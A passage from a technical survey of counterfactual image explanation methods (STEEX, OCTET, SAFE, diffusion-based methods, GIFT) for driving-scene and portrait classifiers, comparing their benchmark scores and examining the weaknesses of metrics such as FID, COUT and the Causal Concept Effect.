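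The combinations that matter for safety on the road are often rare, such as a green light with a stationary car in front of it. CLEAR weakens the part of the classifier's gradient that opposes the generator. This carries a similar risk, because the classifier may be responding there to something that realistic pictures seldom show.

ACE's road generator learned from 10,000 photographs in BDD100K, and the driving-action classifier learned from an extension of the same collection. If green lights mostly appear with moving traffic in both training sets, the generator and the classifier may have learned the same association, and we can't tell from a picture that shows it which of the two was responsible. Spanos and colleagues did not train their editor on the road data, to avoid passing on its biases. The editor still has biases from its original training, but the researchers argue that these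 at least stay the same across all the classifiers they compare.

An engineer can test whether a visible change was needed by undoing it. If the counterfactual image shows a green light and cars with their brake lights off, the engineer can turn the brake lights back on and rerun the classifier to see whether they contributed to the flip. This test does not help with changes that the generator never makes. To find those, the engineer would need a generator trained on other data, or real photographs of the missing combination.

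## Benchmark measurements: flip rate, realism and size of change

Researchers usually test a new search method on a standard set of photographs and publish its average scores next to those of earlier methods. The scores describe how often the search succeeded and what the edited pictures look like. They do not directly measure faithfulness, because nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary classifier's decision. Guo and colleagues list this lack of known answers as a limitation of current methods, including their own MaskDiME.

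### What the scores measure

The flip rate is the fraction of attempts that produce an image the classifier assigns to the target class. Researchers often measure realism and size of change only on the successful images, so a method that fails on difficult photographs can still score well on both.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures realism by comparing two sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of these lists, with the subscript $q$ for the query images and $c$ for the counterfactual images. As defined in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), the distance is

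$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_q-\mu_c\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_q+\Sigma_c-2\sqrt{\Sigma_q\Sigma_c}\big).$$

Lower values count as better, and two sets with the same means and covariances score zero. The formula ignores which original each altered picture came from, so a method that replaced every portrait with somebody else's from the same set would also score zero.

LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares an image with its edited version. It runs both through a trained network and adds up the differences between their features, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It does not separate relevant from irrelevant changes. In the red-light photograph, repainting the trees would probably raise LPIPS far more than changing the small traffic light to green.

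For portraits, researchers also check whether the edit preserved the person's identity. Face verification accuracy is the share of original and edited portrait pairs that a face-recognition network classifies as the same person. Most current methods score close to 100%, so Jeanneret and colleagues added face similarity, which compares the network's features for the two portraits and equals 1 when they are identical. On smile edits, verification accuracy was 98.3% for DiME and 99.9% for ACE, while face similarity was 0.73 for DiME and 0.87 for ACE. For other images, they compute the same similarity with a network trained without labels.

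Another network labels each portrait with 40 attributes before and after the edit, and the mean number of attributes changed is the average number of labels that differ. A second measure, CD, measures whether attributes change together as they do in the training data, with lower values being better. The two often conflict, because changing the attributes that usually accompany a smile improves CD but raises the number changed. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the method from *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* changed 1.32 attributes per smile edit but had the worst CD, 5.08. The method with the best CD, 1.68, changed 2.44 attributes.

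COUT measures how quickly the output flips as the edit is applied. A program copies pixels from the counterfactual image into the query image, beginning with those that changed most, and records the classifier's scores along the way. COUT is the target class's average score minus the original class's. Suppose that only two classes compete and the target's score goes from 0.05 to 0.95. COUT is close to 0.9 if the score jumps after the first few pixels and close to −0.9 if it jumps only with the last few, although the finished picture and its classification are the same in both cases.

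### Scores of three methods from 2026

MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR can be compared on portraits because all three papers follow the protocol that Jeanneret and colleagues set up for ACE, with the same data split and classifiers. The MaskDiME and CLEAR papers also report edits that turn sorrel horses into zebras and vice versa. In the table, sFID is a variant of FID that compares the counterfactual images with photographs of other people or animals. Similarity means face similarity for the portraits and its label-free counterpart for the animals.

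| Data set and classifier | Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ portraits, smile (DenseNet-121) | MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| | FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| | CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet, sorrel and zebra (ResNet-50) | MaskDiME | 99.7% | 32.5 | 39.7 | 0.94 | – |
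| | CLEAR | 99.9% | 24.3 | 31.3 | 0.96 | – |

On portraits, the flip rates differ by at most five images in a thousand. FiRe has the best FID and CLEAR the best sFID, so the ranking depends on which realism score is used. The improvement in FID over older methods is much larger. In the same test, DiME scored 18.1 and ACE 3.21, although they already flipped 97% and 95% of outputs.

On sorrels and zebras, RCSB, an earlier method that redraws one fixed region, had an FID of 8.0, far better than any that the table lists for this pair from the newer methods, but its flip rate was lower, at 94.7%. All three methods in the table come from one group at the Technical University of Denmark, and their papers share most of their authors.

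### Good scores for poor explanations

As in the tests of Monteiro and colleagues, a program that returns every image unchanged gets good scores here on everything except the flip rate. Its FID is zero, its similarity is perfect and it changes no attributes. If the program also added a faint adversarial pattern, the flip rate could rise to nearly 100%, and the other scores should barely change.

Even with a real edit, FID is low partly because most of the picture stays the same. When Zeng and colleagues stopped CLEAR from copying the background from the query image, the flip rate stayed at 99.6% but FID rose from 2.18 to 3.52. The increase came from slight reconstruction errors in regions that were not meant to change.

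Jeanneret and colleagues introduced sFID because of this bias. They split the photographs into two sets, edited one, compared the results with the other, and averaged the scores over ten repetitions. In one test, unfinished pictures from ACE's search had a better FID than a version that had gone through further denoising (1.87 compared with 2.64), even though the unfinished ones could contain visible artefacts. Their sFID scores were practically equal, at 4.63 and 4.61. But sFID does not penalize a method for changing nothing, because comparing unedited photographs with other real photographs would give about the best possible score.

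*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, treats the best values of FID and LPIPS as lying somewhere above zero. Any method can improve its FID by editing less, but this worsens its COUT. The paper varies the strength of each method's edits and plots COUT against FID to compare methods at equal FID. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) recomputes FID and LPIPS with adversarially robust networks, because a method can improve the standard FID through changes with little visible meaning.

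Like the effectiveness test for causal image models, the attribute count relies on a network that may share the classifier's errors. Jeanneret and colleagues used a network fine-tuned on the same collection of faces. Their counterfactual images suggested that the smile classifier responded to high cheekbones, so they photographed someone with high cheekbones who was not smiling. The classifier output "smiling", and red make-up on the cheeks raised its score. If the labelling network has learned the same association, it will record a new smile when people would see a change only in the cheeks.

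Using a second network with the same design as the first has a similar drawback. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) does this for networks that output a number instead of a class. If both networks respond to an edit in the same way, the edit is probably not noise tailored to one set of weights. But both could still be making the same mistake, especially if they were trained on the same images.

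A high flip rate shows that the search reached its goal, but the explanations can still be poor. The version of MaskDiME with stronger gradients and no masks flipped every output but left artefacts. Its COUT was 0.96, higher than the finished method's 0.87, yet it changed 5.71 attributes on average, compared with 2.78. COUT can also improve when a search continues after the output has flipped. Without early stopping, *FiRe* had a COUT of 0.66 instead of 0.62, but its FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47.

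*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions for a faithful counterfactual image. The image must be realistic, similar realistic images must also receive the target class, and the change must point straight across the local decision boundary. Because nobody can check these conditions directly for images with so many pixels, the paper counts how many of the flips also occur in a separately trained copy of the classifier, as Bender and Morik did.

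### Tests with a known answer

A more direct approach is to train a classifier so that it follows a known rule, then see whether the explanations reveal it. The male-only smiles that Singla and colleagues planted were an early example. The most thorough recent study of this kind is by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They planted shortcuts in three data sets:

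- In portraits, a copyright tag in the bottom right corner went with smiling.
- In simple drawings, the task was to classify the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness went with it. The classifier learned to use the background.
- In microscope images of tissue, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

The researchers compared ACE, DiME, its faster variant, FastDiME, and their own method, SCE. SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier. When it makes a second counterfactual image for the same photograph, it blocks the changes it used in the first.

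The researchers checked the flips on a separately trained copy of the classifier and also tested whether the explanations helped to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knew the true rule compared each original image with its edited version. If the edit had not changed the true feature, for example because it changed only the copyright tag, the researchers added the edited image to the training set with its original label. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors on shortcut-free test images that disappeared after retraining.

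| Data set (ResNet-18 classifier) | Method | Flip rate | Flips that also occur in the copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits with copyright tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |
| Squares | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | −3.3% |
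| | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 93.4% |

On the tagged portraits, DiME flipped far more outputs than ACE, but only 11% of its attempts produced a flip that also occurred in the copy, compared with 19% for ACE. DiME's images were also much less useful for repairing the classifier, so someone choosing by flip rate would have picked the worse method. On the squares, all of ACE's flips also occurred in the copy, but this means little because only 3.4% of its attempts flipped the original.

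The copy test favours SCE because SCE already searches using a model trained to imitate the classifier. The gain is a fairer measure in this respect, and SCE had the highest gain in all the planted tests, though its lead was sometimes smaller. On tissue images, SCE removed 22.0% of errors and FastDiME removed 16.3%. SCE's gain fell from 69.6% to 30.9% when a vision transformer replaced the portrait classifier.

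Bender and Morik ran a similar test in 2026, with a shortcut that held in 98% of the training images and a balanced test set of 1,000. On the squares, 36.0% of SCE's attempts flipped both the original classifier and the copy, compared with 96% in the earlier study, but the gain was almost the same, at 88.8%. Their own method flipped both networks in only 17.5% of attempts and still had a gain of 82.6%. A minority of good counterfactual images can therefore be enough to repair a classifier, so neither the flip rate nor the copy test predicts the gain well.

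*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five ways of correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts and found that retraining on counterfactual images improved them most consistently. Bender co-authored all three studies, so they are not independent of one another.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers that take an image and a text as input. Its method measures how much the image and the text each contribute to an output, then flags cases that look unusual for that classifier. Without a shortcut, the text dominated in 71.7% of the chest X-ray cases. After the researchers planted a hospital marker in the images, the image dominated in 77.7%. Across its tests, the method flagged every case with a shortcut in the image and 73.8% of those with one in the text. It raised no false alarms, but each test group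 had only 10 to 15 inputs, so a false-alarm rate of several per cent could have gone unnoticed.

All of these shortcuts were strong, and the researchers knew what to look for. An engineer examining a real classifier has no simulated user who knows the true rule, and the classifier may combine many weak cues instead of relying on one tag.

### Agreement between methods

If two methods give different explanations for the same photograph, at least one may be incomplete. The benchmark papers on MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR compare the methods' scores but not the features they change. Bender and colleagues come closer to measuring agreement. They counted how often each method changed the feature that dominates the classifier's decisions, then divided this by how often that feature dominates. A faithful method should score about 100%.

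On the squares, where that feature was the background, SCE scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%. The four methods therefore gave very different impressions of what the same classifier used. On the tissue images, FastDiME and SCE both scored about 65%, while ACE scored 13% and DiME 2%. These are averages over the images each method flipped, so they do not show how often two methods gave different explanations for the same image.

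Repeated runs of one method can also differ. Guo and colleagues ran each method five times with different random noise and measured the average LPIPS between the results. DiME scored 0.214, MaskDiME 0.040 and ACE 0.017. The researchers attribute much of DiME's variety to changes in irrelevant background. An explanation may be incomplete even when repeated runs give similar results, because the method can find the same feature every time and miss another.

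Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE produced one counterfactual image with a different hair colour and another with altered male or female features. If two methods had each found one of these, both could have been right about the classifier. Agreement is weaker evidence when methods share a generator. On the smaller CelebA portraits, ACE uses DiME's diffusion model, and MaskDiME also reuses existing models without retraining them. If all three drew the same smile, the shared generator could be the reason.

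## Experiments on single driving images

A photograph taken from a car may show a dozen vehicles, several traffic lights and a crossing, all at different distances, whereas a portrait shows one centred face in much the same pose as other portraits. Important details in a driving scene can also be tiny. A traffic light that covers 10 by 20 pixels of a 512 by 256 photograph makes up about 0.15% of it, so a generator trained to minimise average pixel error is penalised very little for drawing the light in the wrong colour.

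Many changes to a street scene can also alter a classifier's decision. Jacob and colleagues mention the colour of traffic lights, road markings, visibility, new pedestrians and an obstacle in place of a car. Even with a complete list, the user would still have to work out which changes were relevant. Three early methods narrow the search. STEEX keeps the layout of the scene fixed, OCTET penalizes changes object by object, and SAFE steers the changes towards regions marked by a saliency map.

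All three use BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 varied driving photographs. Its extension, BDD-OIA, adds 20,000 scenes with yes-or-no labels for four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The driving-action classifiers are standard image networks trained on these 20,000 scenes. They are research models that no car uses, so the results are early evidence about what such networks learn.

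### STEEX: a fixed layout and one style code per class

STEEX first has a segmentation network assign every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. The resulting map is the layout $S_q$. An encoder then computes one style code for each class, which describes what that class looks like in this photograph. The search changes only these codes, and the generator redraws the scene from the new codes and the old layout:

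$$z' = \arg\min_{z}\; \ell\big(f(G(S_q, z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda \sum_{c} \|z_c - z_c^q\|_2^2,$$

where $z_c$ is the code for class $c$ and $z_c^q$ its value in the query image.

The fixed layout makes the two pictures easy to compare, but it prevents the search from adding a pedestrian or moving a car. The shared codes also make the changes less specific. Zemni and colleagues found that STEEX tends to restyle a whole class when only one object matters to the classifier. This is useful for two signals above the same lane, because they change colour together, but parked cars may also change along with the one ahead.

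STEEX flipped more than 99.5% of the classifier's outputs on the driving photographs, with an FID of 58.8. The older Progressive Exaggeration method had an FID of 141.6 after Jacob and colleagues retrained it on the same data. STEEX's driving images were much less realistic than its portraits, which had an FID of 21.9 on smile edits.

The method also introduced region-targeted explanations, in which the search changes only the codes of classes the user chooses. The researchers used these to show that the green light alone was enough to change the decision in the red-light photograph, despite the stopped car. The same kind of search on cars, roads and buildings produced the coloured gleams. A green gleam on a façade could lead to "move forward" and a red one to "stop". These are the colours of traffic lights, so the classifier may respond to coloured light wherever it appears.

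The classifier's sensitivity to the gleams is a real weakness, but it does not show that the classifier normally relies on buildings. A search allowed to repaint only buildings will find changes to them that flip the decision, even if the classifier relies far more on the lights. The published examples show that such flips exist, but two photographs per region are too few to estimate how common they are.

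To check that the explanations depend on the classifier, Jacob and colleagues trained three networks to predict whether a face was young, one from the top of the picture, one from the middle and one from the bottom. The search changed hats and hair more for the first network than for the other two, noses and glasses more for the second, and necks and necklaces more for the third. The explanations therefore reflected known differences between the classifiers. Portraits are an easier case, however, because hair is always at the top and its region is large.

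### The generator's copy

STEEX redraws the entire photograph, including the parts that the search leaves alone. The search therefore starts from the generator's copy of the query image, $G(z_q)$, and any error in the copy becomes part of the explanation. With $f$ now standing for the target class's score, the total change in score is

$$f(x') - f(x_q) = \big[f(x') - f(G(z_q))\big] + \big[f(G(z_q)) - f(x_q)\big].$$

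The first bracket is the effect of the edit, and the second is the effect of copying.

Suppose the red-light photograph scores 0.20 for "move forward" and the output changes from "stop" to "move forward" at 0.50. The copy blurs the brake lights of the car ahead, which raises the score to 0.45. Turning the traffic light green then raises it to 0.60. A viewer would attribute the change in output to the green light, although copying caused 0.25 of the 0.40 rise. If turning the light green had the same effect on the original photograph, the score would reach only 0.35 and the output would stay at "stop".

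Zemni and colleagues require the copy to receive the same output as the query image. This condition would rule out a copy that scored 0.55 but not this one, since 0.45 is still "stop". Publishing the scores of the query image, the copy and the edited version would reveal the problem.

A generator can copy an image very poorly, even before any edit. When Jacob and colleagues trained DiVE's generator on BDD100k, it produced almost uniformly grey pictures. In their tests on larger portraits, a face-recognition network matched only 45.9% of DiVE's unedited copies with the person in the original. STEEX's copies had only small errors.

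Later methods reduce the problem in several ways. MaskDiME puts the original pixels back outside its mask, so copying errors can only occur inside the region it edits. The method of Sevellec and colleagues makes explanations without encoding and decoding. *Counter-DECEIVR* includes a direct control for detectors of faked images. Running the whole procedure without any guided steps flipped none of the outputs, so the flips in that experiment came from the edit.

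### OCTET: forty movable blobs

To let objects move, Zemni and colleagues built OCTET on a generator that composes a street scene from 40 ellipses, or blobs. Each blob has five spatial values (two for position, and one each for size, proportions and angle) and a style code for its appearance. A blob disappears if its size falls to zero or below, so the search can remove or insert objects. The generator learned to use the blobs without object labels, whereas STEEX needs photographs in which people have labelled the regions.

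The first of its two optimization stages makes the copy. An encoder $E$ proposes blobs for the query image, and the computer then refines them by minimizing

$$\text{LPIPS}\big(G(z), x_q\big) + \|G(z)-x_q\|_2^2 + \|h(G(z))-h(x_q)\|_2^2 + \|z-E(x_q)\|_2^2.$$

The first two terms make the copy look like the photograph. In the third, $h$ stands for features inside the classifier, so this term preserves even small details that affect the decision. The last term keeps the blobs near the encoder's proposal.

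The second stage changes the blobs until the output flips. Its distance term adds up the changes to each blob's spatial values $\phi_k$ and style $\psi_k$:

$$d(z_q, z) = \sum_{k=1}^{40} \|\phi_k-\phi_k^q\|_1 + \|\psi_k-\psi_k^q\|_1.$$

This formula uses absolute changes, while STEEX uses squared ones. Moving one car by 1 unit gives a sum of squares of 1, while moving ten objects by 0.1 each gives only 0.1, so a squared distance favors spreading the change over the scene. The sum of absolute changes is 1 in both cases, so moving ten objects has no advantage unless they affect the classifier more. As a result, people have fewer differences to inspect.

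Zemni and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ on this distance for all four actions. OCTET's flip rate ranged from about 80% to 100%, and the settings that flipped fewer outputs generally produced images closer to the query image. OCTET's images had a better FID than STEEX's. A version that changed only styles also stayed closer to the query images than STEEX did, as measured by LPIPS. The full version's LPIPS scores varied widely because moving an object raises the score more than changing its style does.

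In one photograph, the classifier predicted that the car could turn left. An unrestricted search reversed this prediction by moving the cars parked on the left closer. When the researchers allowed only one yellow car to change, the search shifted that car to the left, and when they allowed only the road to change, it added a double line. Each edit reversed the prediction by itself. A reader shown only the first edit could easily have concluded that road markings had no influence.

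Another search produced a result the researchers had not expected. The car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, yet the classifier did not output "stop". Moving that car closer and making its lights stand out more changed the output, as one would hope, but so did adding another vehicle with its brake lights on. The classifier may be adding up red light from anywhere in the scene instead of detecting whether the car ahead is braking. The presence of the extra vehicle could also have changed the output, regardless of its lights. Inserting the same vehicle with its lights off would help separate these explanations. Zemni and colleagues say only that the finding could warrant further investigation.

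OCTET can explain more than classifiers. Zemni and colleagues applied it to a perception model that marks the drivable area, with separate labels for the car's own lane, the lanes beside it, and everything else. They took the model's output for a photograph, redrew part of it by hand, and searched for an image that would make the model produce the redrawn version. They only had to change the loss, which now compares labels across the picture instead of scoring a single decision.

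The search added broken white lines to make the model count a side lane as drivable, and a double yellow line, in one case with hatching, to make it exclude the lane. When a car occupied part of a lane, the model could exclude that part and keep the rest. These edits match what a driver would expect. They are also easier to judge than a flip from "stop" to "move forward", because the output changes at a specific place in the image and an engineer can see whether the changed marking is next to it. The evidence is a few examples, without a flip rate. The researchers' other test, a user study, concerned the turn-right classifier.

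### SAFE: saliency maps as a guide

Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object to explanations that depend on features a user has selected. If the user selects the traffic lights, the resulting change might not be minimal, because a smaller change to a car might also have crossed the decision boundary. This objection is fair for region-targeted explanations, which are deliberately restricted, but it does not apply to STEEX's ordinary search, which can change the style of every class.

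Their alternative is to let the classifier's saliency map point to the region. The generator receives the photograph, the map and the target class, and produces a new image. During training, it also has to turn that image back into the original. A further term penalizes changes to pixels that the map rates as unimportant:

$$L_{\text{fuse}} = \|(x_q-x')\circ(1-s)\|_1,$$

where $s$ is the saliency of each pixel, from 0 to 1. Changing a pixel by 0.4 costs 0.04 where the saliency is 0.9 and 0.36 where it is 0.1.

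Samadi and colleagues argue that saliency maps contain information about the decision boundary, so changing salient pixels produces images close to it. The penalty does not guarantee this, because it penalizes even large changes in salient regions only lightly, including changes that go far beyond the boundary. In one example, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. This may well have been more than was needed to flip the classifier's decision, and the image does not show which of the three changes mattered.

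The training also weakens the link to the classifier. The generator is trained using a second network that reproduces the classifier's labels, so the classifier influences the edit only through those labels and its saliency map. The researchers did measure the flip rate on the classifier itself, and they compared SAFE with two image-translation networks that did not use saliency maps.

| Method | Flip rate | Average pixel change | FID |
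|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 56.4% | 0.039 | 19.3 |
| AttentionGAN | 55.1% | 0.009 | 28.9 |
| SAFE, penalty weight 1 | 93.8% | 0.021 | 28.5 |
| SAFE, penalty weight 5 | 91.4% | 0.026 | 29.2 |

The flip rate was much higher with the saliency map. Samadi and colleagues write that the heavier penalty keeps the new image closer to the original, but the average pixel change went up with it.

They also report more realistic images than STEEX and OCTET, with an FID of 28.5 against 61.4 and 55.0. However, they took the figures for the two older methods from earlier papers, which used photographs with four times as many pixels and a different classifier network. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

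SAFE infers from its pictures that the classifier has learned to focus on relevant features, because the changes fall on vehicles, pedestrians and lights. But the training penalized changes anywhere else, which partly explains why they are concentrated there. If the saliency map gave a building a low value, SAFE would be unlikely to discover the coloured gleams that STEEX found.

### Diffusion methods on the same photographs

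Diffusion methods have since produced far better scores on BDD100k. Guo and colleagues collected the results below, taking those for the older methods from earlier papers. A dash means no value was available.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5% | 58.8 | – |
| DiME | 90.5% | 7.94 | 0.24 |
| TIME | 81.8% | 51.5 | 0.15 |
| ACE | 99.9% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 3.19 | 0.85 |

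Part of the fall in FID from STEEX to ACE comes from the pixels that ACE leaves unchanged, since STEEX redraws the whole picture. The ranking was similar on BDD-OIA, where ACE had an FID of 2.09 and MaskDiME 5.43. Guo and colleagues consider MaskDiME better than ACE at changing the colour of traffic lights, a difference that neither FID nor the flip rate would show. OCTET is better suited to questions about a vehicle's position because its blobs can be moved, while a mask that covers a tenth of the picture leaves little room to move a car.

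Several newer methods have no results on road scenes. *FiRe* reports results on faces and chest X-rays, and Sevellec and colleagues show examples on handwritten digits and small photographs of single objects. Good results on such images are weak evidence that a method will work on street scenes, as DiVE's grey copies showed.

### Planners, pedestrian detectors and traffic signs

Research from 2026 has moved from models that predict labels such as "stop" to models that plan a path. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the intended route. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and selects one. To edit a photograph, they use an object detector to list its contents, a vision-language model to write an instruction that suits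 the scene, and an image editor to carry it out. For example, they add pedestrians only where there is a crosswalk.

In one scene, turning green lights red changed the selected path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. The motion history and the route stayed the same, so the difference came from the image. But the researchers chose these edits in advance, and the procedure does not search for the smallest edit that would change the path. It tests factors that an engineer already suspects, while STEEX and OCTET can also reveal unsuspected ones, such as the gleams on buildings.

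Gagvani and colleagues also split the planner's internal activity into separate features, found those that reacted to an edit, and strengthened each one by hand to see whether the planned path involved more braking. The direction of the effect matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation was only 0.17. A feature's response to a red light therefore poorly predicts what the planner will do about it. The researchers warn that flawed edits may have affected the results, and the experiment did not test what would happen if the planner's path were followed.

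An edit is valid if it made the requested change, left everything else alone and produced a possible scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* describes an unusually careful check of validity. Five people rated the results of three object-removal tools for realism, complete removal of the object and its traces, and preservation of the surroundings. The best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5, ahead of the others at 3.65 and 3.40, because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers then discarded any pictures that still contained traces, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. Such a glow could easily keep a planner braking, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the car had not mattered.

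For pedestrian detectors, some of the closest evidence comes from comparing groups of real images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several detectors and reports that miss rates were on average 21.1 percentage points higher for people with hidden joints in the lower body, 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. People standing behind parked cars are a typical case, but they may also be farther away or in busier streets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the legs. A counterfactual image could isolate it by adding a car in front of a pedestrian the detector had found and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

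*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) argues that causal reasoning should guide the search for counterfactuals, because unconstrained changes can add noise and implausible details. The correct label for a speed-limit sign depends on its number, not on the trees behind it. Editing the number would show whether the classifier can read the sign. If editing the trees also changed the output, an engineer would have found a fault, so a search confined to the causes of the correct label would miss the cases that matter most for safety.

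## Experiments that repeat one edit across many driving scenes

In one of the photographs that Zemni and colleagues edited, moving a yellow car to the left reversed a turn-left prediction. This suggests the general hypothesis that cars on the left prevent the classifier from predicting a left turn. To test it, an engineer can make the same edit in many other photographs and record how often the prediction changes and in which direction.

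### From image pairs to a rule in words

GIFT, which Zablocki and colleagues published in its final form in 2026, automates both the guess and the test. It has five stages:

1. Generate counterfactual images for many query images. For driving scenes, OCTET supplies them.
2. Have a vision-language model describe how each pair differs, for example that a lane was clear and now has a taxi in it.
3. Give all the descriptions to a language model, which proposes rules. It sees the classifier's outputs only as 0 and 1, so it cannot guess a rule from the name of a class.
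4. Test each rule by adding or removing the concept it names and running the classifier again.
5. Combine promising rules and test the combinations.

The vision-language model sometimes describes changes that are not in the pictures, so a proposed rule is only a hypothesis until stage 4. More pairs help the language model ignore such errors. In the experiments of Zablocki and colleagues, three pairs were enough to find a rule in simple synthetic scenes, but driving scenes needed about 20.

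GIFT also depended on the counterfactual pairs. It found 11 of 12 known rules in synthetic scenes when the researchers described the difference between the two images of each pair, but only 4 when they described each image separately. When they asked a language model to guess the biases of a turn-right classifier without image descriptions, it listed generic possibilities such as the weather, the time of day and bicycle lanes, and missed the actual bias.

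Editing hundreds of images for every rule is slow, so stage 4 starts with a correlation filter. A vision-language model records whether each validation image contains the concept $c$, and the filter computes

$$\text{DI} = \frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}.$$

$H(c)$ measures the uncertainty about whether an image contains the concept, and $I(c;y)$ measures how much knowing the classifier's output $y$ reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if the concept and the output are unrelated, and 1 if the output is always enough to tell whether the concept is present. A concept that never occurs in the validation images has no score, because $H(c)$ is then zero. This could exclude rare hazards, such as an overturned lorry, before anyone has tested them.

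*OCCAM* (2026) also combines effects from many images into general rules, but it only removes concepts and never adds them.

### The Causal Concept Effect

For rules that pass the filter, GIFT measures the Causal Concept Effect (CaCE). Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the classifier assigns image $x$ to the class of interest and 0 otherwise. Let $x^{+c}$ be the image with the concept added and $x^{-c}$ the image with it removed. For $N$ images,

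$$\text{CaCE} = \frac{1}{N}\left|\;\sum_{x \text{ without } c}\big[f(x^{+c})-f(x)\big] \;+ \sum_{x \text{ with } c}\big[f(x)-f(x^{-c})\big]\;\right|.$$

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "cannot turn right" and 0 otherwise, and is tested on 100 photographs. Sixty have no car in the left lane, and adding one changes the output from 0 to 1 in 18 of them. The other 40 already have a car there, and removing it changes the output from 1 to 0 in 10 of them. Each of these changes counts as +1, so the effect is $(18+10)/100 = 0.28$. Adding the car changed 30% of outputs and removing it changed 25%, so the combined figure also depends on how many scenes already contain the concept.

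Flips in opposite directions cancel when the changes in $f$ are summed. Suppose $f$ is 1 for "stop" and 0 for "move forward", and an editor adds a lorry to 100 photographs. On 14 open roads the lorry blocks the way, and the output changes from "move forward" to "stop". At 14 junctions it hides a red light, and the output changes from "stop" to "move forward". The sum is $14 - 14 = 0$, although adding the lorry changed 28% of the outputs and half of those changes were dangerous.

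Zablocki and colleagues treat a score near zero as a sign that the concept does not affect the decision, which is true only if flips in opposite directions have not cancelled out. They take the absolute value to make the score independent of which class is called 1, but this doesn't prevent cancellation because they take it after adding up the flips. Reporting the number of flips in each direction would solve the problem.

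Averages can hide a lot of variation in real street scenes too. Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, made small changes to street photographs, such as removing litter or repainting a crossing. A model scored each street on a ten-point scale for how safe from crime it looked. Across 177 edits the mean change in score was +0.37, but individual changes ranged from −3.6 to +3.8. The mean change was +0.74 in Santiago and −0.14 in Abuja.

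*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) instead estimates the probability that changing one concept is enough to flip the output in a stated direction, so flips in opposite directions can't cancel out. For a classifier of young and old faces, hair colour had a stronger effect for men than for women. An engineer could likewise report results separately for day and night scenes, or for junctions and open roads.

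### Recovering known rules in synthetic scenes

Zablocki and colleagues first tested GIFT on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders. They trained 12 classifiers, one for each combination of six rules and two network designs (a convolutional ResNet and a vision transformer). GIFT received no information about the rules. For each classifier, the language model proposed one to six candidates, and the researchers measured their effects on 200 pictures.

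| Rule the classifier learned | ResNet: effect of this rule | ResNet: best other candidate | Transformer: effect of this rule | Transformer: best other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan object | 62.2% | 50.9% | 63.1% | 50.5% |
| Purple object | 71.2% | none | 70.2% | 53.0% |
| Metal object | 24.2% | 8.6% | 37.4% | 36.4% |
| Rubber object | 29.8% | none | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Yellow rubber object | 67.2% | 57.6% | 71.7% | 49.0% |
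| Red metal object | 61.6% | 42.9% | 70.7% | 43.4% |

The correct rule ranked first for 11 of the 12 classifiers. For the ResNet that detected red metal objects, the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object", with effects of 43% and 12%. The researchers combined the two by hand, and the combination scored 62%.

The scores of 24% to 72% are much lower than they should be. The classifiers classified 96% to 99% of validation pictures correctly, so with perfect edits every correct rule would score close to 100%. For example, adding a cyan object to a picture without one should nearly always flip the output of a cyan detector. The low scores suggest that many edits failed, for instance by leaving one of several metal objects in place, or that the classifiers responded differently to edited pictures. The scores can rank rules, but they are poor estimates of how strongly a concept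 influences the classifier. Even the ranking could be wrong if the editor were better at drawing some concepts than others.

One of the 11 successes was also very close. For the transformer that detected metal objects, the correct rule, "metal object", beat "red metal object" by one percentage point, or about two pictures. The margin was small because adding a red metal object also adds a metal object. The correlation score separated the two rules far more clearly, at 83% for the correct rule and 15% for the other.

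### Finding a planted bias in a driving classifier

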